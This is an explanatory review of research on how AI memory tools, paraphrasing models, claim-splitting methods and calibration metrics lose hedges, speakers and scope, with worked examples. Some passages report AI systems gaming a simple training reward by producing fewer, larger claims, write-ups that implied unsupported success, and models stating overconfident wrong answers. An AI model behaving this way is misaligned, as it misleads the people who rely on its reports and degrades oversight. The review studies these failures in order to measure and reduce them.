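An assistant that works over many sessions can't reread everything, so some memory tools have a model extract "facts" from a conversation and store only those. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two of these tools, mem0 and LangMem, on invented conversations. Early in each one, somebody casually mentions that a colleague called Alice is now an administrator, and the conversation moves on. Alice later loses that status and can only view files. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then uses the stored memory to decide whether to grant her requests for access.

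When the conversation included the correction, both tools updated their records, and the agent wrongly granted none of the 16 requests. When Alice lost her status outside the conversation, both tools kept a flat statement that she "was promoted to admin and is handling deploys", without the original hedge or any sign that it might be out of date. The agent then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem, although nobody had lied or tampered with anything.

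Kwon also wanted to know whether an agent reacts to the source of a remembered claim or to how firmly it is worded. To find out, Kwon skipped the memory tools and gave five models the same false claim in different wordings:

| Wording | Requests wrongly granted |
|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% in all five models |
| The same, with "a user states" | About 80% in four models, 47% in one |
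| Alice is *probably* an admin | 0% in two models, 24–40% in three |
| Alice is *reportedly* an admin | 81% in four models, 68% in one |

The mix of requests set the ceiling of 81%, so four of the models treated "reportedly" exactly like a plain fact. In their written reasons, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 never treated the word as a reason for caution, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out in 18 of 19 cases that nobody had verified the claim, but granted the request anyway. Of the newer models that Kwon added, only GPT-5.4 gave hearsay wording much less weight, wrongly granting about 5% of requests.

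In the newspaper's sentence, "probably" therefore protects a later reader better than "officials said" does. A reader who remembers the speaker but forgets the hedge will often make the same decision as one who forgets both.

Keeping the original wording helped, but only if the model reading it took the hedges into account. A third memory tool, which stored each remark word for word, kept the hedges that mem0 and LangMem removed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then stopped granting the requests, while the other four models mostly behaved as before. In another test, Kwon instructed the extracting model to preserve any hedge or mention of a speaker. Wrong grants based on hedged hearsay fell from 45% to 10%. The agent still acted on firm, well-founded statements, so the instruction had not simply made every memory sound doubtful.

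All of these scenarios were constructed, and there were few of them. The test of outdated remarks, for example, used four conversations per condition. The rates therefore don't show how often real memory tools cause such errors.

### How much weight models give to hearsay

Kwon's agents mostly had to answer yes or no, which can hide a small loss of trust. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured probabilities instead. Each test item had a short scene, a statement about it, and one new sentence that made the statement either more or less likely. A model estimated the statement's probability with and without the new sentence. Jhang introduced the new sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and changed nothing else.

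When GPT-6.1 Sol "learned" the new sentence, supporting sentences raised its probability by 25.9 points on average and opposing ones lowered it by 24.7, an average shift of 25.3 points in the expected direction. When "someone said" the same sentences, the shifts were 23.3 and 16.5 points, an average of 19.9. Hearsay therefore moved its probability 5.4 points less.

Jhang ran this test on 15 configurations, each pairing a model with a way of running it. Sentences presented as learned moved the probabilities by 16.1 to 28.9 points. In 13 configurations, the effect of hearsay was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller. Jhang could not establish a difference for the other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B.

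This is compatible with Kwon's results. Hearsay does shift most models' responses by a few points, but that is seldom enough to change a yes to a no.

Hearsay also made models move their probabilities in the wrong direction more often. The share of these reversals rose in all seven configurations Jhang compared, by 2.5 to 5.8 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, it rose from 7.9% to 12.5%. In one example, the scene has two football players in a game, and the statement is that they are college players. When Gemma 4 26B "learned" that the players were all 10 years old, its probability for the statement fell from 80% to 0%. When "someone said" so, the probability rose from 80% to 100%. The model seems to have rejected the remark as absurd. Jhang also suggests a more general reason, which is that people who choose to add "someone said" sometimes imply that they don't fully believe the claim.

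Some reversals are only noise, because models don't give the same number every time. When Jhang repeated a question to the two smallest models in the original test, their answers differed by about 8 to 10 points on average. But this noise should affect both wordings equally, so it doesn't explain why reversals became more common with hearsay.

Jhang warns that nobody knows how large the correct update would be. The people who wrote the test items recorded only whether each new sentence should raise or lower the probability, not by how much, so a gap of 5 points might be too small, too large or about right. Jhang also used only one form of hearsay, from an anonymous "someone". Officials with access to the power company's records deserve more trust than that, but the results don't show whether models would trust them more.

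### Drafting

Even a note that still has its speaker and hedge can lose them when a model turns it into prose. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied rewriting by itself. They asked five models to paraphrase sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, to rewrite the scientific ones as news, and to simplify the medical ones for patients. If c is how certain a text sounds on a scale from 0 to 1, the change for each rewrite is

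δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

and "certainty distortion" is the share of rewrites for which δ isn't zero. In practice, they estimated δ by asking GPT-5.4 mini which of the two texts sounded more certain.

In one radiology report, a doctor wrote that lung disease might explain a feature of an X-ray. A small model, Qwen3 8B, stated as fact that it did. When models simply paraphrased scientific sentences, they changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of them, depending on the model. For news rewrites, the range was 44% to 75%. The judge that measured these changes found one in only 24% of news versions written by people, although those writers had not been given the same task. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

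The 129 human annotators in this study often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain, as people generally do, so the totals probably include some changes that many readers wouldn't notice. Random disagreement is a less likely explanation for the direction of the changes, because it would produce about as many decreases in certainty as increases.

Research systems often rewrite the same material several times. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased its own paraphrases of radiology sentences, the share that sounded more certain than the original rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. Scientific sentences changed mostly in the first round and then stayed about the same.

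Telling the models to keep the original certainty, on top of instructions to preserve the meaning and add nothing, reduced distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common. Belem and colleagues point out that this balances the errors but doesn't prevent them, since roughly two in five rewrites still changed the certainty. A developer who looked only at average certainty would miss these errors.

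Lower randomness didn't help preserve hedges either. Peters and Chin-Yee found that models overgeneralize less at temperature 0, where they always choose the likeliest next word. But Belem and colleagues found more distortion when models chose words this way, and most of the additional changes made the text sound more certain. A setting that keeps a claim's scope narrow may therefore not keep its hedge.

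Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors in finished reports back to the agents that introduced them. The orchestrator, the agent that assembles the final report, introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit. These figures are partly a product of the method, which works backwards from the report and stops at the first agent it finds that made a mistake. If an orchestrator drops a citation from a sentence that was already wrong in the notes, the whole error is attributed to the orchestrator. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation mistakes.

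They then changed what AI-Q's orchestrator reads, replacing the researchers' notes with extracts from the sources that the notes cited. The share of statements with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the overall quality score hardly changed. The standard errors are about 4 points, so a gain of 5 points on 50 questions is promising but uncertain. An instruction not to use uncited information did about as well. Extracts also give the orchestrator a chance to keep phrases such as "officials said" and "probably", because it reads the original sentences. Claim records that store the speaker and the hedge separately would do the same.

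### Judges that ignore reported speech

The automated judges that developers use to find false statements can also overlook who made a statement. In a June 2026 preprint, Rodrigues reported that errors spread through a team of AI agents when every agent sees all the others' messages. The new version, *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026), finds that the judge in the earlier work had overlooked who made the statements, and it withdraws the claim.

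In the main experiment, three agents plan a trip, and the booking agent's instructions name the wrong city. The original judge flagged anything in a message that was incompatible with the facts of the trip, so it would flag "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona", even though that statement accurately reports someone else's mistake. By this judge's count, sharing all messages raised the error rate from 28.9% to 55.4%.

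The earliest outputs no longer existed, so in October Rodrigues had three other models re-score a later set. For each fact, they recorded whether a message stated a wrong value as fact or only attributed it to someone else.

| Share of facts | Messages not shared | Messages shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value asserted | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Wrong value only reported | 14.8% | 36.9% |
| Either | 27.3% | 47.3% |

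Almost all of the increase came from agents mentioning a colleague's error. Asserted errors changed by −2.1 points (95% interval −4.6 to 0.4). Of 50 messages from the other two agents, 49 reported the wrong city as somebody else's claim and one gave the right city. The judges rated none of the messages as adopting the error.

A research assistant faces the same risk if a judge like the original one scores its reports. The sentence "Officials said the outage was deliberate, but engineers later found a failed transformer" is accurate, even though the officials' claim turned out to be false. A judge that penalizes every mention of a false claim would mark it down. Training on those scores would teach the model to leave out what the officials said, or to avoid reporting disagreements at all.

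Rodrigues's result still needs confirmation, because the main comparison has only ten trials with shared messages and people have not yet checked the judges' labels. When the agents ran on a Llama model, 2 of 40 messages from the other agents did assert the wrong city. In November, Rodrigues added 40 new trials per condition. In these, sharing messages lowered asserted errors by 5.1 points if two Claude judges had to agree on each error, but raised them by 1.6 points if either judge was enough. Mentions of wrong values increased under both rules.

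## How can a report be split into claims without losing source, hedge or scope?

Suppose a research assistant writes, "Investigators believe group X attacked the plant to raise prices, causing the shortage." This sentence covers an event, a culprit, a motive and an effect, and "believe" is its only hedge. A checker has to split it into separate claims to find out which ones the evidence supports. Researchers call this claim decomposition, and many methods lose the speaker, the hedge or the link between the claims.

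### From a sentence to separate claims

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, describe a system called Claimify, in which a language model does the first three of these steps:

1. Selection. The model keeps sentences that contain something checkable and cuts the rest. From "The iconic American flag has 50 stars", it should drop "iconic".
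2. Disambiguation. The model works out what words such as "they" refer to, and which of two possible readings the writer meant. If the surrounding text doesn't settle the matter, Claimify discards the sentence.
3. Decomposition. The model splits what is left into claims that make sense alone. It puts context that it has inferred in brackets, so that a reader can tell it from what the writer wrote.
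4. Verification. Another system searches for evidence on each claim and judges whether the evidence supports it.

Rewriting a claim so that it makes sense without the surrounding text is called decontextualization. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) distinguishes decontextualization, which adds information, from decomposition, which divides sentences. The added information can itself be a claim. For example, a report might mention that investigators suspect group X and then say "The attackers used a stolen truck." Replacing "the attackers" with "group X" makes the sentence easier to look up but turns the suspicion into an attribution claim.

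Leaving context out also causes errors. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, John Smith says on a podcast about electric vehicles that he supports government regulations, and a system extracts only "John Smith supports government regulations". Because the extracted claim has lost its scope, a checker that finds Smith opposing regulation of AI would mark it false, although the original sentence was right. To detect such cases, Metropolitansky and Larson write the fullest version of each claim they can, search for evidence on the short and full versions separately, and compare the results.

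### Methods from 2023 to 2025

The best-known early method is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. It splits a text into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and calculates

score = supported facts / all facts

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) reviews the methods that followed FActScore. A short answer can get an inflated FActScore because it makes few claims, so SAFE (2024) also sets a target number of facts. It replaces pronouns and vague references in a separate step. VeriScore (2024) extracts only verifiable claims and keeps details such as time and place with them.

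Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with both of these and with DnD, which splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt. They ran the comparison on answers that Microsoft Copilot had written from web searches.

| Method | Claims that follow from the source text | Coverage | Claims with enough context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.9% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 64.7% | 78.3% |
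| SAFE | 96.6% | 74.6% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 76.9% | 78.4% |

Coverage is how accurately a method kept the checkable parts of a sentence and left out the others. VeriScore's claims were almost all faithful to the text, but they missed 44% of the checkable parts. About a fifth of each method's claims failed the context test, so Claimify's advantage there is small. Metropolitansky and Larson designed both Claimify and the tests. GPT-4o extracted the claims and did most of the grading, though the two researchers checked samples by hand.

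### One sentence, split two ways

A naive system might split the sentence about the plant into four bare facts:

- Someone attacked the plant.
- Group X carried out the attack.
- Group X wanted to raise prices.
- The attack caused the shortage.

These four claims leave out the investigators and the word "believe". If the investigators are wrong, the original sentence can be true while all four claims are false. The split therefore fails the test in the table's first column, which requires every extracted claim to be true if the source text is true. However, a high average score on that test is weak evidence that a method keeps hedges. If one claim in a hundred depended on a hedge, a method could drop every hedge and still score 99%.

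Not every sentence can be treated as a list of facts joined by "and". "Investigators believe A" doesn't imply A, and "A because B" also means that B explains A. *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) explicitly treats sentences as such lists, which works for many of them.

Some tests reward splits that lose a causal link. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, split "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline" into "The database crashed at 09:18 UTC" and "The website went offline". This split gets full marks on two of their measures, which check for leftover clauses and for missing names, dates and numbers, because neither detects the lost claim about cause. A third measure compares the pieces with reference answers, but in one of their test sets those references were built by splitting at words such as "because". That word appears in 72% of the sentences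 in the set's smaller version, so a model that kept the causal link would probably gain little.

A more careful split of the sentence about the plant looks like this:

| | Claim | Type | Who vouches for it | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Someone attacked the plant. | Occurrence | Investigators, who "believe" it | – |
| B | Group X carried out the attack. | Attribution | Investigators, who "believe" it | A |
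| C | Group X's aim was to raise prices. | Intent | Investigators, who "believe" it | A, B |
| D | There was a shortage. | Occurrence | The writer, without a hedge | – |
| E | The attack caused the shortage. | Effect | Unclear | A, D |

Claim D is easy to miss because the sentence presupposes the shortage. The sentence doesn't make clear whether claim E, that the attack caused the shortage, comes from the investigators or the writer. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss the same ambiguity in a sentence about John, who stressed the support he received from executives, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". John may have talked about mentorship, or the author may have added an interpretation. If the context doesn't resolve the ambiguity, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including the clear parts. That is reasonable for a fact-checking score, but a research assistant should go back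 to the source to find out who made the claim.

If a report says that investigators believe A, B and C, copying "believe" onto each claim is safe, but it can understate their confidence in some of them. Suppose the investigators think there is a 70% chance that all three are true. Each claim must then be at least 70% likely, and they may be certain of A. A program that stored 70% for each claim and then multiplied them would get 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34, about half of what the investigators meant. The hedge applies to the whole statement, so each claim should be stored with a note of where its hedge came from.

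TriQua preserves the speaker in another way. It stores a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, with optional qualifiers for details such as time, cause or source. Its instructions tell the model to keep words such as "may", and to treat a report of what somebody said as the main fact. The first part of the sentence would become:

(investigators, believe, group X attacked the plant to raise prices)

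This keeps both the speaker and the hedge, but the event, culprit and motive are still together in the object. A checker would also be testing whether investigators believe the story, not whether it is true.

TriQua leaves out speculation that has no named source. In one example from its instructions, a writer suspects that a city plan "is just a way to push a specific political agenda", and the correct output is an empty list. That suspicion is an intent claim, and it goes unchecked because TriQua omits it.

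In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) describe a model that must list the relations that give a sentence its meaning before splitting it into claims. These include who said what, what caused what, and what the writer denies. The model must then preserve them in the separate claims. The paper doesn't report how often the model preserves each kind of relation.

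### How the split changes the score

Two methods can find the same error in a text and still score the text differently. Liu and colleagues give the example of a short text stating that France is in Europe and has a 2026 population of 64.5 million, excluding the overseas departments. Suppose only the year is wrong. VeriScore extracts two claims, one of them false, so the score is 50%. TriQua counts the location, population, year and exclusion separately, so three of the four are correct and the score is 75%.

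Hedged sentences can produce a bigger gap. Suppose the investigators believe everything in the sentence about the plant, but the evidence shows only that someone attacked it. The naive split gives the sentence 25%, because the evidence supports one of its four facts. A method that extracts the single fact "investigators believe this" gives it 100%. Using one score as a training reward would produce a different model from using the other, and a developer couldn't tell from either score that the culprit, motive and effect are unproven.

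*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) confirms that FActScore depends on the method of splitting, and that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better split. For one method, the original sentence supported only 86% of the pieces. The paper recommends removing unsupported pieces before checking the rest against outside evidence. This would catch an invented detail and, if the filter is strict enough, a dropped hedge. It wouldn't restore a missing causal link, because the source would still support every remaining piece.

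Very small pieces have another cost. Many systems accept a sentence only if every piece passes. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true pieces, and its mistakes are independent, a true sentence in 2 pieces passes 90% of the time (0.95²), but one in 11 pieces passes only 57% of the time (0.95¹¹). In Magomere and colleagues' tests on single sentences, their own method produced about 2 pieces on average and FActScore's about 11. Across all their tests, which included much longer texts, the results were:

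| Method | Average pieces per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 65.9% |
| Magomere and colleagues | 8.1 | 71.8% |
| VeriScore | 8.3 | 69.8% |
| FActScore | 22.9 | 65.5% |

Macro-F1 measures how well the final verdicts matched human labels, weighting supported and unsupported texts equally. The methods that produced very few or very many pieces scored worst. FActScore's pieces included trivial ones such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date", which add to the count without testing anything a reader would doubt. DyDecomp often leaves a response whole, which makes false claims easier to overlook among true ones, and it recognized only 8% of unsupported responses in one test set.

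Magomere and colleagues trained their model partly by reinforcement learning. In one version the reward was too simple, giving points only for correct formatting and for leading the checker to a good verdict. That version learned to produce fewer, larger pieces, and its score rose from 67.5% to 72.7% on biographies like those in its training data but fell from 68.6% to 64.9% on a more varied test set. The full version first imitated examples from a larger model, and its reward also included a checklist, with points for keeping necessary qualifiers and adding nothing ungrounded. It scored 67.2% on the varied set, still slightly below the untrained model.

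Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, also used three measures of a good split as a reward. Completeness is how well the pieces together cover the original, correctness is the share of pieces that the original supports, and semantic entropy is higher when the pieces don't repeat each other. Huang's largest model, with 0.78 billion parameters, scored 99.0% on correctness, compared with 94.8% for the much larger Qwen3-32B, but was slightly less complete than Qwen.

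None of these measures separately scores whether a claim keeps its speaker or hedge. Huang trained the correctness checker on unsupported examples taken from other parts of the same text, so none of them differed from the original only by a missing "probably". The test texts were also simple, averaging about 1.5 pieces each.

Splitting a claim doesn't always make a single overall verdict more accurate. With the best of Huang's fact-checkers, balanced accuracy was 74.7% on whole claims, 73.3% when GPT-4 split them and 72.4% when Huang's model did. Liu and colleagues gave a strong model short claims and the relevant evidence, and it scored 86.2% without splitting and 85.9% with TriQua. A smaller model scored 87.6% without splitting and 83.5% with TriQua. But accuracy rose by an average of 3.76 percentage points when Eliav and colleagues had reasoning models split a claim, find evidence for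 each piece and give a verdict in one continuous process.

These experiments test whether splitting a sentence helps a checker give a yes-or-no verdict on the whole sentence. A research assistant that must give the attack, culprit, motive and effect different grades has to separate them even if splitting doesn't help the checker. The checker can still read the whole original sentence when judging each part.

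### A record for each claim

Existing systems keep some of the information that splitting a report tends to lose. According to *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026), a 2017 program called MinIE shortened facts but kept negation, words such as "may", quantities and the source in separate annotations. *Clarify, Then Focus* itself analyzes customer-service conversations. It records who made each statement, links the statement to the original remark and tags any qualification, such as "after I move" from a customer who plans to cancel but hasn't yet.

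*CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a system for answering questions about finance, labels each claim by type, and one of the types is for causes. It doesn't record which claims depend on others, so that each can be checked independently. If a report about an attack were split this way, a system could reject the claim that names the culprit and still accept the claim about that culprit's motive.

A fuller record would combine these features. Here are two entries for the sentence about the plant, supposing that it comes from a newspaper and that the assistant has found some other evidence against group X:

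| Field | Attribution | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition | Group X carried out the attack. | The attack caused the shortage. |
| Claim type | Attribution | Effect |
| Source | Investigators ("believe"), in Monday's newspaper | Monday's newspaper; unclear whether investigators said it |
| Scope | This attack only | This shortage; the article doesn't say how much of it |
| Likelihood | Likely | No estimate yet |
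| Analytic confidence | Low, because the investigators haven't published their evidence | Low, because nobody has estimated supply without the attack |
| Depends on | Someone attacked the plant. | Someone attacked the plant; there was a shortage. |

The source field keeps the investigators' word, "believe". The likelihood field records the assistant's judgment, which may differ from theirs. If a later article names another suspect, the assistant can change the attribution entry without changing the effect entry. It would also need to recheck any claim about group X's motive, because that claim depends on the attribution.

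No published test seems to show whether a record with all these fields improves reports. Such a record would make some errors easier to find, because a blank field is more noticeable than a missing word in a paragraph. But a model can fill in a field carelessly, and a false "high confidence" in a neat table may look more reliable than the same words in prose.

Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, proposes a similar structure for scientific claims:

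C = Claim(h, s, b, m)

Here h is the hypothesis, s is the strength of the claim, b is the boundary within which the claim applies, and m is its modal status, for example "possible", "supported" or "demonstrated". The hypothesis corresponds to the proposition in the record above, and the boundary to its scope. Strength and modal status partly overlap with likelihood, but they describe how much a writer asserts and aren't probabilities. Li's formula has no field for claim type or source. Li keeps the evidence and whoever evaluates it separate from the claim, and compares them with the claim in a separate step.

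In that step, Li asks what evidence a claim requires and what support the evidence provides. If a field of research can put both on one numerical scale, the difference is the claim-evidence gap:

gap = evidence required − support provided

A positive gap means the claim is too strong. The writer can then look for more evidence or change any of the four parts of the claim. Li's example is an AI system that suggested existing drugs for acute myeloid leukemia (AML), some of which worked against cancer cells in the laboratory. "The system discovered new treatments" is too strong a claim. Li instead writes that selected candidates showed anti-tumor activity "in specific AML cell-line settings", which weakens the claim and narrows its boundary.

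The evidence may also support every sentence in a report but not what its title or a figure implies. Li therefore distinguishes literal claims from implied ones. For example, the write-ups in Epoch AI's experiment contained no direct falsehoods but suggested that the models' methods worked. A list of claims made by splitting a text into sentences will miss the implied ones unless someone adds them.

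Li's paper is a conceptual proposal. It includes an illustrative simulation with invented data but doesn't test whether models or people can apply the scheme consistently. Li also says each field must decide what evidence a claim requires, which is the hardest part of using the formula.

### Verbs that contain several claims

A single word can contain several claims, so splitting a sentence at its commas and conjunctions won't always separate them. "Murdered" means that someone died, that another person caused the death and, usually, that they meant to. "Sabotaged" means that someone damaged or disrupted something and that they intended to. "Interfered" means that someone meddled, but many readers will also take it to mean that the meddling changed the result. The word is therefore risky for an event such as the 2016 election, where the agencies assessed Russia's actions and aims but not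 their effect.

Even the careful split above uses "attacked", which implies that the damage was deliberate. An engineer may be sure that the plant exploded without knowing whether anyone attacked it. If the source describes an explosion, the assistant should record that first and the attack as a separate claim.

Denials that use such words are particularly unclear. "Group X did not sabotage the plant" could mean that the plant is fine, that somebody else damaged it, or that group X damaged it by accident. A checker that only marks "Group X sabotaged the plant" as false leaves the same three possibilities open.

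Methods that rely on grammatical boundaries will miss these combinations. Tran and colleagues detect unsplit claims by checking for additional clauses, so "Group X sabotaged the plant" should pass as a single claim. Splitting every word into its parts would go too far. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" could eventually yield "California exists", and they leave atomicity, or how small the pieces are, out of their evaluation of splits. A research assistant can sensibly stop splitting when the parts rest on the same evidence and deserve the same confidence. For example, "murdered" needs splitting on the day a body is found, but may not after an undisputed murder conviction.

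That rule requires judgment, and people may apply it differently. No published study seems to measure how well annotators agree on whether a claim concerns occurrence, attribution, intent or effect, or on how to split verbs like these. The closest results concern simpler decisions. Three annotators working with Metropolitansky and Larson judged whether sentences contained a factual claim. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final round, after they had discussed their disagreements.

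Magomere and colleagues asked three experts to judge finished splits, for example whether each claim was verifiable and clear. All three agreed in 74% to 93% of cases, depending on the question. Deciding how to make the split seems harder. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, had people and language models extract facts from German administrative documents. Agreement varied widely even after several revisions to the guidelines. Annotators differed over how finely to divide a sentence and whether to repeat a condition in every piece that depended on it. Only two people annotated the same three documents, so this is weak evidence about people in general. But if one annotator repeats a condition and another leaves it out, the claim's scope can change, and so can the verdict.

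## How is confidence measured when a report makes many claims?

Researchers can't tell from a single claim whether its confidence level was right. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that a foreign service leaked the mayor's emails, and it turns out somebody else did it. The model may still have been right to say 70%, because three in ten such claims should be false. Researchers therefore collect many claims, find out which are true, and compare the results with the confidence the model gave them.

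### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Suppose an assistant makes ten claims. It gives five of them a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are true. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.6, and two of those are true.

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level p, the share of true claims at that level is p:

P(true | confidence = p) = p

This assistant is overconfident at both levels, since only 80% of the claims it made with 0.9 confidence were true, and only 40% of those it made with 0.6 confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) describes three scores that researchers report together because a problem that doesn't show up in one score can show up in another.

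**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts claims into bins of similar confidence and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (claims in bin / all claims) × |share true − average confidence|

For the ten claims, that is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. A perfect score is 0.

**The Brier score** compares each confidence c with the outcome z, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

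Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − z)²

A true claim stated with 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a false one adds 0.81. The average for the ten claims is 0.225, and lower is better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. Developers can therefore also use it in training.

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. The assistant's six true and four false claims form 24 true-false pairs. The true claim has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24 ≈ 0.71, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

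If the assistant instead gives all ten claims a confidence of 0.6, ECE falls to a perfect 0 because six are true, but the confidence levels no longer distinguish true claims from false ones. AUROC drops to 0.5, and the Brier score worsens slightly to 0.24. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns about this case. AUROC has the opposite weakness because it depends only on the order of the confidence levels. It would still be 0.71 if the assistant had used 0.2 and 0.1 instead of 0.9 and 0.6.

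### How a pooled score hides merging

Suppose a model makes 100 claims and gives every one a confidence of 0.8:

| Claims | Number | True | Confidence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 80 | 72 (90%) | 0.8 | 0.1 too low |
| Intent | 20 | 8 (40%) | 0.8 | 0.4 too high |
| All | 100 | 80 (80%) | 0.8 | None |

The pooled expected calibration error (ECE) is 0, but a reader who believes the intent claims will be wrong more often than right. The model gave its weak and strong claims the same confidence, so its overconfidence in the weak claims cancels out its underconfidence in the strong ones.

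A better model would give the occurrence claims 0.9 and the intent claims 0.4. Its pooled ECE would also be 0, so that score doesn't distinguish the two models. The Brier score and AUROC do, improving from 0.16 to 0.12 and from 0.5 to 0.75, but they don't show which claims were the problem. The AUROC of 0.75 also makes the model look better than it is, because it comes entirely from separating occurrence claims from intent claims. Within each type, every claim still has the same confidence, so a reader can't use it to decide which of the 20 intent claims to believe.

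Calibration therefore has to be reported separately for each claim type, and so does discrimination. Statisticians call a strict version of this multicalibration. It requires confidence to match accuracy in every group on a chosen list, even if the groups overlap. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) measures the error for a group g as an average of squared gaps:

error(g) = Σ P(confidence = p | g) × (p − share true at p in g)²

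In the example, this error is 0.01 for occurrence claims and 0.16 for intent claims, but 0 for all claims together. The method then finds the group and confidence level with the largest error, corrects the confidence there, and repeats. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) instead trains a separate correction for each group. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) applies multicalibration to long texts, and *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) continues the work on multicalibration.

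No published benchmark seems to report calibration separately for claims about occurrence, attribution, intent and effect. Existing methods for measuring calibration by group could do this, since they work with any groups that people can label, but there is no large set of claims labeled for both type and truth. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) presents a method for finding inputs where confidence is off without fixing the groups in advance. It might reveal a problem with intent claims even if nobody had labeled them.

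Such a benchmark would need many claims of each type. With 8 true claims out of 20, the 95% interval for the true share runs from roughly 22% to 61%. The interval excludes 80% but is too wide to identify a better figure. One report may contain only two or three intent claims, so researchers would have to combine many reports.

A benchmark's designers would also have to decide how to score a claim that depends on another claim. "The service leaked the emails to unseat the mayor" is false if somebody else leaked them. But if the model meant "assuming the service did it, there is an 80% chance that this was the aim", the claim should be scored only if the service did it. A benchmark that mixed these two readings could count a mistake about who leaked the emails as a mistake about motive. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) lists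 confidence in claims that depend on each other as an open problem.

### Four ways to get a confidence level

All these scores need a number for each claim, and researchers get it in different ways:

| Method | What it uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probabilities the model computes for the words of its answer | They depend on the wording as well as the claim |
| Repeated sampling | How often the model gives a compatible answer when asked again | A model can make the same mistake every time |
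| Verbalized confidence | A number the model writes, such as "80%" | The number may have little to do with the evidence |
| Hedging words | Words such as "probably", which someone converts to numbers | The same word can mean different things |

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends that evaluators say which signal they tested, and notes that users rely on what a model writes and does. A report's reader normally sees only the last two kinds of signal in the table.

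Tokens are the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time. Multiplying their probabilities makes every long sentence look improbable, so researchers often take the root of the product that matches the number of tokens. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the product is 0.324 and its fourth root is about 0.75. This root is a typical probability per token, not the probability that the sentence is true. "Group X did it" and "The culprit was group X" make the same claim but can get different scores.

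Repeated sampling handles differences in wording by comparing the answers' meanings. One version, semantic entropy, groups answers that mean the same thing and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. If nine in ten answers fall into one group, the entropy is low. It is also low if the model repeats the same error every time, such as one it learned from a mistaken article.

Verbalized confidence is easy to collect but tends to be high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models reported 88% confidence in their answers on average. Their confidence varied with difficulty, but not enough. They were overconfident on the hardest level of one test, where they reported 34.2% confidence, and underconfident on an easier level, where they reported 80.5% and were right 92.0% of the time. If intent claims are harder than occurrence claims, the same tendency would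 produce errors like those in the 100-claim example.

Recent models also make confident mistakes. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six labs, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In a condition with buried evidence, the models gave 167 wrong answers. They stated a confidence above 80 out of 100 for 120 of these (72%) and below 50 for 15. A reader who double-checked only the low-confidence answers would therefore have missed most of the errors. These figures don't show how often confident answers were wrong, because they leave out the correct answers.

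*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) is closer to the report setting because it covers individual claims in biographies. Of 100 claims, 83 were supported and 5 contradicted. The model's average confidence was 0.919 for the supported claims and 0.830 for the contradicted ones, which is far too high for false claims. It still ranked the claims fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.884. These figures are very uncertain because only five claims were contradicted.

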